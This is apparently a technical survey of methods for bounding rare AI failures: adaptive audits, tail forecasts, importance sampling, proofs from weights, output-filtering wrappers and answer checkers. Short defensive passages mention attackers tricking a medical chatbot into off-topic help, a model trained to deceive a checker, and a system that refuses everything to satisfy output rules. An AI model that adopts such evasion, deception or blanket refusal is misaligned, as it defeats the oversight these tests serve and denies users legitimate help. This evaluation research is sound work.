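An unsuccessful search gives an upper bound only if we assume something about how reliably the search finds failures. Suppose a search has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure in any system that has one. If it finds nothing, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system never fails. But a black-box search that covers only a small part of the domain can't guarantee that chance for every possible system, because it would miss most of the intervals where errors could be hidden.

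Cascade is the adder that fails when a carry runs through two further columns. A tester who suspects long carries can expose it with a single sum, 555 + 446. But a hundred random sums with long carries would miss the hidden interval in the earlier example more than 99 per cent of the time. In that example, the first number is 4217 and the second is from 3000 to 5000.

### Auditing with cases chosen along the way

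In adaptive testing, the tester uses earlier results to choose the next case and to decide when to stop. Practitioners often grade only 10 to 50 cases this way. The average score on those cases is a poor estimate of overall accuracy, because the tester has sought out the hard ones.

A May preprint by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, works out what such a test can establish. It defines a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs and on which the system's average score $V(S)$ is below a threshold $c$. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that there are no failure modes:

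$$V(S) \ge c \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ with a share of at least } \varepsilon$$

In terms of error, this means that no group above the minimum size has an average error of more than $1-c$.

At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random input from it and grades the answer. The evidence is an e-process, the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. In the simplest version, the winnings after $t$ tests are

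$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\Pr(Y_k;\, c-\delta)}{\Pr(Y_k;\, c)}$$

where $Y_k$ is the result of test $k$, $\Pr(Y;\gamma)$ is the probability of that result if the accuracy is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ sets how far below the threshold the auditor expects the accuracy to be. With $c = 0.85$ and $\delta = 0.25$, a right answer multiplies the winnings by 0.6/0.85, or 0.71, and a wrong answer by 0.4/0.15, or 2.67. If the hypothesis is true, every eligible group has an accuracy of at least 85 per cent, so the winnings don't grow on average, whichever group the auditor picks. The bet therefore stays valid if the auditor changes groups, and winnings of 20 again reject the hypothesis with 95 per cent confidence.

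In a group with 40 per cent accuracy, the winnings typically grow by 57 per cent per test and reach 20 after about seven tests. At 70 per cent accuracy, they typically grow by only 5 per cent per test and take about 60 tests to reach 20. At 80 per cent, the group is still a failure mode, but the winnings tend to shrink because the auditor bet on a much lower accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues make two improvements. The auditor can estimate from earlier results which accuracy to bet on, and can divide the stake among bets that start at different times. The second change helps because finding a weak group takes time, and twenty right answers at the start would reduce a single bet to about a thousandth of its initial value.

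Rejecting the hypothesis shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that some group above the minimum size scores below the threshold. It doesn't identify the worst group or measure its accuracy. Failing to reject the hypothesis is not by itself evidence that the system is robust.

The preprint therefore adds a second null hypothesis, that the auditor picks only failure modes from test $m$ onwards. It proves that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting this hypothesis before test $m$. From then on, correct answers count as evidence against the hypothesis, and the system passes the audit if that evidence is strong enough. Formally, a pass means only that at least one group picked from test $m$ onwards was not a failure mode. A pass shows that the system has no failure modes only if the auditor's strategy would eventually settle on one whenever one existed, and the proof of this also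 requires the budget $m$ to grow without limit.

In the first experiment, the researchers simulated right and wrong answers to the 448 science questions in GPQA. They set the threshold at 85 per cent and the minimum group size at 5 per cent. Three of the four simulated models were weak in chemistry, with accuracies ranging from 25–40 per cent in the worst model to 60–77 per cent in the mildest. The researchers ran 100 audits per setting, each using up to 250 questions. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors that learned from earlier results detected failure modes far more often than fixed sampling plans, which frequently passed faulty models. No method reported a failure mode in the model that had none.

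These weaknesses were not rare, since chemistry makes up 42 per cent of the questions. The worst model's overall accuracy was at most 75 per cent, so an ordinary random sample would have revealed a problem too.

The second experiment audited a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor worked only from the text of each item, yet it learned to sample more often from categories with lower agreement.

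The hypothesis is stricter than these categories suggest, because any set of inputs counts as a group. If the model always gives the same answer to the same item, the 12 per cent of items it got wrong together form a failure mode.

An evaluator can confirm the hypothesis by bounding the overall failure rate tightly enough, without having to trust an auditor. For the thresholds in the GPQA experiment, 398 random tests without a failure are enough at 95 per cent confidence. Adaptive search is more useful for refuting the hypothesis.

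The evaluator can check whether an auditor is strong enough by running it on a system with a known weak group, as in the GPQA experiment. If the auditor generates test cases instead of drawing them from real inputs, its results apply only to the distribution it generates. A failure mode found this way may make up less than the minimum share of real inputs.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

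Some failures are so rare that a test of feasible size will probably contain none, but they still matter in a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million responses would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Jones and colleagues forecast such failures from the queries that come closest to causing them. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the expected loss $e(x)$ if the loss is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. If a query's probability is one in 1,000, a single test will usually find no failure, but the probability still shows that the query is riskier than most.

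Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. The method converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln e(x))$, and assumes that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, one of the standard shapes in the theory of extreme values. For large $n$, the score $\psi_n$ that one query in $n$ exceeds then satisfies

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives

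$$-\ln Q(n) = Cn^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}$$

so every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the logarithm of $Q(n)$ by the same factor.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

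| One query in | Elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>-6</sup> | evaluation |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>-4</sup> | evaluation |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>-2.67</sup>, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>-1.78</sup>, or 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>-1.19</sup>, or 6.5% | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few measurements it is based on. If the second measurement were $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 per cent.

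The curve gives estimates of three quantities. The first is the largest expected error among $n$ random queries, which can be far below the worst-case error over the whole domain. The second is the share of queries whose expected error exceeds some threshold. The third is the chance of at least one bad response to $n$ queries, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

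The main experiments used machine-written requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

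Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific output, which the researchers could calculate from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were correct 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

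The method assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the evaluation data and that later queries come from the same distribution. If the highest scores curve away from the fitted line, the first assumption is doubtful. An evaluator can also make a forecast from a tenth of the queries and compare it with the results on the rest. Neither check would reveal a separate kind of failure that none of the evaluation queries comes close to triggering. The method can't forecast a deterministic adder's errors, because every pair has an elicitation probability of 0 or 1 and there is no gradual tail to fit. The forecasts have no confidence intervals, so they are estimates rather than guarantees.

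### Importance sampling

Random sampling needs about $1/p$ draws to see one event of probability $p$ (*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, 2026). Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a proposal distribution that favors regions where failures seem likely. It then weights each loss by the input's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal, as in the tests for several environments.

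Suppose an adder fails on 100 of the 10<sup>8</sup> pairs, or one in a million, and the tester suspects that the failures all have 4217 as the first number. The tester draws half the inputs from the 10,000 pairs that begin with 4217 and half from the whole domain. If the suspicion is right, about one draw in 200 fails, and each failure has a weight of about 0.0002. After 20,000 draws, the tester has about 100 failures and can estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 10 per cent of that rate. Sampling only from the whole domain would take about 100 million draws to find as many failures.

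If the failures are elsewhere, 20,000 draws will miss them all about 99 per cent of the time, and the estimate will be 0. In most of the remaining cases, the tester will see one failure with a weight of 2, and the estimate will be 100 times too high. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but that doesn't help a tester who runs it once.

If 20,000 draws produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, whether or not the suspicion is right. This is no better than the bound from 10,000 ordinary random tests. The proposal reduces the number of draws needed to estimate the failure rate in the suspected region, but not the number needed to rule out failures elsewhere.

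Because half the draws come from the whole domain, no weight in this example can exceed 2. Other proposals may give some failures almost no probability, so the rare draws that hit them have enormous weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even if the proposal produces many failures. Typical signs are a few weights that dominate the total, or estimates that change greatly between runs or proposals. These signs may be absent if every run misses the same region.

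Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on failures with known probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight simple distributions over strings of tokens. The rare event occurred when the model ranked a particular target token highest as its next output. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup>. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 model calls.

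One of their proposals adjusts the probability of each token separately, according to its average effect on the target's score. The other uses a random walk over whole inputs, so it can account for combinations of tokens. Both estimate the failure rate under a stated input distribution and depend on the search reaching the inputs that cause most of the failures.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

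A search can miss a failure even when its probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

They apply a similar idea to activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses an output. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works as follows:

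1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, chosen so that the parts are uncorrelated across inputs.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial examples.
4. Count the share of these that would produce the target output.

If both parts contribute equally to the event, the method needs about $p^{-1/2}$ samples to get a positive estimate. For a one-in-a-million event, that is about 1,000 samples, compared with a million for random sampling. If one part alone determines the event, the method needs about as many samples as random sampling.

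The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose each part is unusually large on one input in 1,000, the two are never large on the same input, and the model fails only when both are large. The parts are almost uncorrelated and the model never fails, but recombining them predicts one failure in a million. More samples do not remove this kind of bias. When Wu and Hilton greatly increased the sample size, the estimates improved, then levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling.

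They scored each estimate by the loss $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
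| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

These losses make the methods look more usable than they are. Many raw estimates were 0, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice. Wu and Hilton's experiments also covered only single-token outputs, while most harmful behaviour takes many tokens.

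### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Later methods split a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in a million. Parulekar and Liu apply this to a model's activations. They draw samples from a distribution fitted to the activations and keep those closest to producing the target output. They then copy the samples they kept, move the copies slightly and repeat with a stricter cut-off. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage.

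This replaces the independence assumption with an assumption that the fitted distribution resembles the real one, including in its tail. An evaluator can check the estimates for more common outputs against direct counts, but a distribution that matches those counts may still be wrong for rarer outputs.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat recombined activations on the same small models with one and four layers, and roughly tied with them on those with two layers. Recombined activations tended to overestimate, so they could do better if underestimates counted much more. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer that bias, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound on any particular probability.

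Liu and colleagues estimate the expected error on one fixed prompt instead of the failure rate over many inputs. Their method generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then continues about the same number from each group. For example, if there are two groups and 10 of 1,000 equally weighted partial responses look risky, the method continues 500 copies drawn from those 10. Together, the copies keep the risky group's original 1 per cent of the total weight. The final estimate is the combined weight of the responses that fail.

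The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the responses, but it can vary widely between runs if the grouping is uninformative. Repeating the whole procedure can reveal some of this variation, though several estimates of 0 may only mean that every run missed the same failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies responses to a fixed prompt, and describes combining several proposals so that the estimate doesn't rely on just one. Even an exact result for one prompt gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error over all prompts.

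### The cost at one in a million

The table compares the methods at a probability of one in a million. The figures for importance sampling and stages assume the favourable conditions in the examples above, with independent draws at every stage.

| Method | Result | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | about 3 million |
| Random sampling | Failure rate with a 10% standard error | about 100 million |
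| Importance sampling, right region | Failure rate with a 10% standard error | about 20,000 |
| Six stages of one in ten | Probability with a 10% standard error | about 32,000 |
| Recombined activations, equal parts | A positive estimate of the failure rate | about 1,000 |
| Extreme-value forecast, 1,000 queries | Expected error that one query in a million exceeds | 100,000 to 500,000 |

The forecast needs only about 1,000 runs if the evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific output directly. Adaptive auditing for groups that make up at least 5 per cent of the total doesn't apply here, because with an overall failure rate of one in a million, the error rate in such a group is at most 0.002 per cent.

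Only the 3 million random tests give an upper bound without assuming anything about where the failures are or how the tail behaves. An evaluator who can't run that many can try a method that needs fewer on a system with planted failures of known probability, such as an adder altered to fail on 100 chosen pairs. Whoever runs the method should not know which pairs were chosen. If the method misses the planted failures, the evaluator should put little trust in a low estimate for the real system. Even if it finds them, the evaluator still needs a reason to think that the real failures are no harder to find.

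## Guarantees from model internals or from checking each answer

An evaluator who sees only a system's answers can't rule out a failure on an untested input. Someone who can read the weights may be able to, because the weights determine how the system responds to every input. A developer can also leave the system unchanged and put a filter or checker between it and the user. The guarantee then covers only the outputs that get through.

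### Proving accuracy from the weights

A trained network is a fixed calculation made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. A program called a verifier can therefore use the network's weights to compute a range that must contain its outputs for a whole set of inputs. For example, if a neuron outputs $\max(0, 2x-y)$, and $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every wrong one, the network is right on every input in the set.

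The ranges are often too wide to be useful. If a later neuron computes $x - x$ in a roundabout way, the result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. Slack of this kind builds up over the layers. Most earlier work, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, proved only local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same under small changes to one chosen input. They wanted a statement about the whole domain. For a finite domain $X$ with all inputs equally likely, they prove that

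$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} e(x) \le 1-b$$

where $b$ is the proved accuracy. This is still an average, but it needs no confidence level, because the proof involves no sampling.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each model had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. The researchers studied how one model works and confirmed that the others work the same way. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the weight the attention mechanism gives it by about 3.4, and the rest of the network mostly copies the number with the most weight.

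Each proof has two parts. People first prove by hand that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any model with this design. A computer then runs the calculation on a particular model. The number of arithmetic operations in that calculation is a good measure of the proof's length, since the handwritten part is short by comparison.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses the mathematics of attention to show that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on simpler sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value. For example, 5, 12, 40, 7 can be certified by checking the sequences ending in 7 that are made from 40, 7 and 5, and those made from 40, 7 and 12. The shortest proofs also group together all numbers well below the largest and use the worst case for the whole group. Any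 sequence the calculation can't settle is counted as an error.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Lump small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the attention scores and a minor path too | about 2 million | 28.3% |

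A proof that uses little compute loses accuracy by taking the worst case of each part of a score separately. If one part depends on $x$ and $y$ and another on $y$ and $z$, the proof may combine $y = 3$ in the first with $y = 50$ in the second, though no input has both. The refinement moves the average effect of $y$ into one part before taking the worst cases, which removes much of this error and doubles the proved accuracy.

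Gross and colleagues had no such remedy for what they call structureless noise. They replaced several of the model's matrices with simple approximations, each close to the original. But a proof has to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, and this made the resulting bound worthless. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about the typical case, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

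Random testing gives a tighter bound on the failure rate than the 34-million-step proof. One failure in a thousand random tests gives an upper bound of 0.47 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a tenth of the proof's 4.7 per cent. But the proof also identifies a set of inputs, about 95 per cent of the domain, on which the model is certainly right, so the worst-case error on that set is 0.

### Extending the proofs

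Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The models get all 3,481 pairs right, as a computer can confirm by running them. The aim was to prove something about the middle layer, with its 512 neurons, without running every pair. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve:

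$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0, \cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a candidate answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. After setting aside a part that is easy to handle exactly, they show that the slope of the remaining curve is at most 2. This limits the gap between each rectangle and the curve, and adding up these limits bounds the error for all pairs at once. This is a Lipschitz argument with a constant derived from a formula instead of guessed.

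The number of steps in the proof is proportional to the number of weights. The proof gives an upper bound on the layer's relative error of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, while the true error is 3 to 5 per cent. It also covers only one layer's output and does not bound how many sums the model gets wrong.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of networks that combine two permutations of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. A person supplies an explanation of how the network works, and a program uses it to build an idealised version of the network. The program then calculates the margin by which the idealised version scores the right answer above the others, and how far the real network's scores can deviate from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct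 only if the deviation is too small to change the answer. A false explanation weakens the bound, but the bound still holds, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the explanation. The method runs three times faster than trying every input, and it proves an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the trained networks.

All of these proofs took a person's insight into one kind of model on one task. A June preprint, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), sets out a way to generate them automatically. It uses a crosscoder, which is like the sparse autoencoders that measure concept coverage but describes all of a model's layers with a single dictionary of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest error of this description at layer $l$, then

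$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an error and $\tau_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. If each layer can triple an error, a starting error of 0.01 may grow to 0.81 after four layers, before counting any new ones.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The bound for the whole model was vacuous, and only bounds within a single layer were informative. Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of descriptive accuracy. That should make later proofs tighter, but it hasn't yet produced a useful bound for the full model.

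Compact proofs are still a long way from certifying a large language model, so for now they may be more useful for testing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as such a test, since a more accurate and simpler explanation should lead to a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

### Filtering the output

A wrapper can give a guarantee for a much larger model if the property is simple enough. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a health service whose chatbot should answer only medical questions. Users may try to trick it into helping with tax fraud, and ordinary safeguards offer no guarantee against unforeseen tricks.

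Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ the probability of the same response under the guide, which never sees the prompt. For a response of $N$ tokens, the wrapper works as follows:

1. Draw a response $y$ from the main model.
2. Return it if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $k$ is a threshold chosen in advance.
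3. Otherwise try again, up to $T$ times in total, and then decline to answer.

The bound takes only a few lines to derive. If a response passes the test in step 2, then $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$. The chance of drawing it in any given round is at most $L(y \mid x)$, so it is also at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Adding up the $T$ rounds gives the probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the user receives it:

$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

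If the response fails the test, the user never receives it and the bound holds trivially. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including ones written by an attacker.

Suppose $k$ is 3, $T$ is 1 and a response has 20 tokens. If the guide assigns each token of some tax advice a probability of 1 in 100, the bound is $(8/100)^{20}$, or about 10<sup>-22</sup>. If it assigns each token of some medical advice a probability of 1 in 5, the bound is above 1 and so sets no limit. An attacker can't defeat the wrapper by asking the model to repeat a forbidden sentence, because the request makes the sentence very likely under the main model but still unlikely under the guide, and the wrapper rejects it. The wrapper accepts a forbidden response only when the main model was unlikely to produce it.

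Emde and colleagues call a system certified at level $\epsilon$ if the bound is at most $\epsilon$ for every response in a forbidden set. Nobody can list all forbidden responses, so they use a finite dataset of off-topic ones instead. For a service that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, they suggest an $\epsilon$ of about 10<sup>-9</sup>. That is low enough for one particular response, but if a prompt could elicit any of a thousand forbidden responses, each with probability 10<sup>-9</sup>, the service might produce about 300 a year. Bounding the total would require adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses, including every paraphrase, which they say is intractable.

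The largest main model in their experiments was Llama 3 8B. Its guide had 184 million weights and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The developer has to train the guide and run it on every response. At a level of 10<sup>-5</sup>, the wrapper rejected 15 per cent of acceptable medical answers.

A guide trained from scratch on a narrow topic has a poor grasp of language. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, therefore start from an existing model with a billion weights. Their method, PRISM, fine-tunes it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones. One version raises the probability of the medical answers and lowers that of the others. Another turns the guide into a classifier that scores each response as medical or not. Both papers report results on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research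 questions. A question counts only if the main model chooses the right option and the wrapper accepts the reference answer:

| | No certificate | Level 10<sup>-5</sup> | Level 10<sup>-10</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, reported by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, adjusted probabilities | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
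| PRISM, classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The size of the improvement depends on whether one compares against VALID's original figures or those from the rerun. The version with adjusted probabilities does not improve on the original figures, but the classifier does well against both sets. A harder set of off-topic responses might explain the rerun's low scores, since the least favourable response in the set determines the threshold.

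The derivation above uses only the fact that $G(y)$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so it works for any positive score, including the classifier's. But a classifier's scores, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1 over all possible responses, so a small bound on each forbidden response limits the total even less.

Neither method ensures that answers are correct. A similar wrapper for an adder would block poetry but let through the wrong sum 555 + 446 = 901. The guide never sees the prompt, so it can't tell whether a tax chatbot's response of "Once a year" answers a question about how often a tax report is due or how often to shower, as Emde and colleagues acknowledge. False medical advice is also on topic. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing correct PubMedQA answers and having a language model write convincing explanations for them. Given one true and one false explanation, the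 classifier would rate the false one as less acceptable about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for VALID. These ratings are useful as a warning signal, but the certificate doesn't cover false answers that are on topic.

### Checking each answer

To catch that error, the developer needs a checker that tests whether the answer is right. An exact checker for addition recomputes the sum and withholds any answer that differs. With such a checker, Cascade, the adder that fails on long carries, never gives a user a wrong sum for the 10<sup>8</sup> pairs, but it gives no sum for 450,000 of them.

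Like a self-corrector, an exact checker has no practical use for addition. A faster check that compares remainders after division by 9 would reject 901 in place of 1001 but accept 1010. Checking is worthwhile when it is reliable and much easier than finding the answer. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed product $C$ of $A$ and $B$, one can draw a random column $r$ of 0s and 1s and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes about three million multiplications. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it passes 20 rounds, with a new random column each time, less than once in a million.

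For other tasks, the system can supply evidence that makes its answer easy to check. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) develops this idea by training "self-proving models". Its main example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model answers 18 for 252 and 198, and gives the numbers 4 and −5 as a proof. The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. By that equation, any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so none can be larger than 18.

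A proof can also be a conversation in which the checker asks random questions and the model answers them. In either case, two separate statements describe the result. The checker is sound if, for every input $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every attempt to prove it,

$$\Pr[\text{checker accepts } y \text{ for } x] \le s$$

The model's proof rate is an average over the target distribution $P$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\text{checker accepts the model's answer}] \ge \beta$$

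Soundness is a worst-case guarantee that depends only on the checker, so one proof covers any model, including one trained to deceive. In the divisor example, $s$ is 0. The proof rate depends on the model, and an evaluator has to estimate it from random tests.

A model can have a high proof rate and still never succeed on some inputs. With an exact checker, Cascade has a proof rate of 99.55 per cent on random pairs, but it will never give an accepted answer to 555 + 446, however often it retries. If a missing answer counts as a failure, Cascade's worst-case error is still 100 per cent. Even when retrying helps, if $s$ isn't 0, making $t$ attempts raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer to as much as $ts$. Splitting the sum at random can produce the missing answer, but most tasks can't be split this way.

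Amit and colleagues train their models on examples of accepted proofs and by rewarding them for proofs that the checker accepts. Their experiments used small transformers, but soundness does not depend on model size because the checker does not use the model's internals.

The same is true of formal proof checkers such as Lean. If the checker has no bugs, an accepted proof establishes the stated theorem, whoever or whatever wrote it. The remaining risk is that the stated theorem isn't the intended one. For example, if a programmer asks for a sorting program and requires only a proof that its output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output cont

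 the same items as the input.

### Properties that people can specify

All of these guarantees cover only what someone can state precisely. Gross and colleagues say that their approach works for any aspect of performance with a formal specification. Finding the largest of four numbers has such a specification, but writing a legal memo does not, and neither does most of what people ask language models to do. VALID uses examples of forbidden responses instead, so its certificate is only as good as those examples.

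Checking a narrow property can still be useful, and is sometimes all that a user needs. A hospital could check that every dose a system suggests is below the limit for the patient's weight. A law firm could check that every case cited in a research memo exists in a database. A lawyer would still have to read the memo, but wouldn't have to look for invented cases. These checks apply to every output and don't depend on how well anyone has tested the model.

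The reply is convincing when the written property rules out the harm itself, but weaker when the property is only a sign of quality, because a model can satisfy it and still do damage. For example, a dose below the limit may be of the wrong drug. A system that refuses every request also satisfies any rule about what it must never output, so the developer should report how often it gives a useful answer alongside the guarantee. A guarantee's value also depends on who is asking for it. A topic certificate gives some protection to a health service that worries about paying for off-topic conversations, but none to a patient who worries about bad medical advice.

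## Checking and wording a guarantee

Suppose a developer gives a reviewer a certificate stating, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system's failure rate is at most 0.3 per cent, because the system answered 1,000 prompts and the grader found no failures. The arithmetic is right, but the bound holds only if the prompts were independent draws, the grader caught every failure, and the system and its inputs stay as they were during the test. The reviewer should check each of these conditions before anyone relies on the figure.

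### Prompts that share a template

Test writers often make prompts by filling in templates. Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates with ten versions each. A model that misreads a template will probably fail several of its versions, so ten right answers on one template are weaker evidence than one right answer on each of ten templates.

The within-template correlation $\rho$ is 0 if versions of a template fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With $v$ versions per template, $n$ prompts carry roughly as much information as

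$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(v-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth 1,000/5.5, or about 182, and a clean result supports a bound of about 1.6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only approximate for a clean result, but it works well here. For a model that fails half the time on a few bad templates and never on the rest, the correlation is about 0.5 and a direct calculation gives 1.5 per cent.

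Failures that cluster by template usually reveal this problem, but a clean result has no failures, so it gives no estimate of $\rho$. The reviewer can use an estimate from a weaker model tested on the same templates, or avoid needing one by counting templates instead of prompts. If the tester drew the 100 templates independently, the chance that a template's ten versions include a failure is at most 2.95 per cent, and the failure rate can't be higher, whatever the correlation. A better test would use one prompt from each of 1,000 templates.

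The correction is unnecessary if the 100 templates are all that users will ever send, in equal proportions, and the tester filled them in independently. It matters when the templates represent a larger population. NIST's generalized accuracy also refers to a larger population, unlike its benchmark accuracy.

### Graders that pass wrong answers

If a grader passes a share $a$ of all failures as correct, the test bounds only the failures it can see, and the corrected bound is

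$$p \le \frac{p_U}{1-a}$$

where $p_U$ is the uncorrected bound. If the grader passes a fifth of failures, 0.3 per cent becomes 0.375 per cent. Combined with the shared templates, the bound rises to about 2 per cent.

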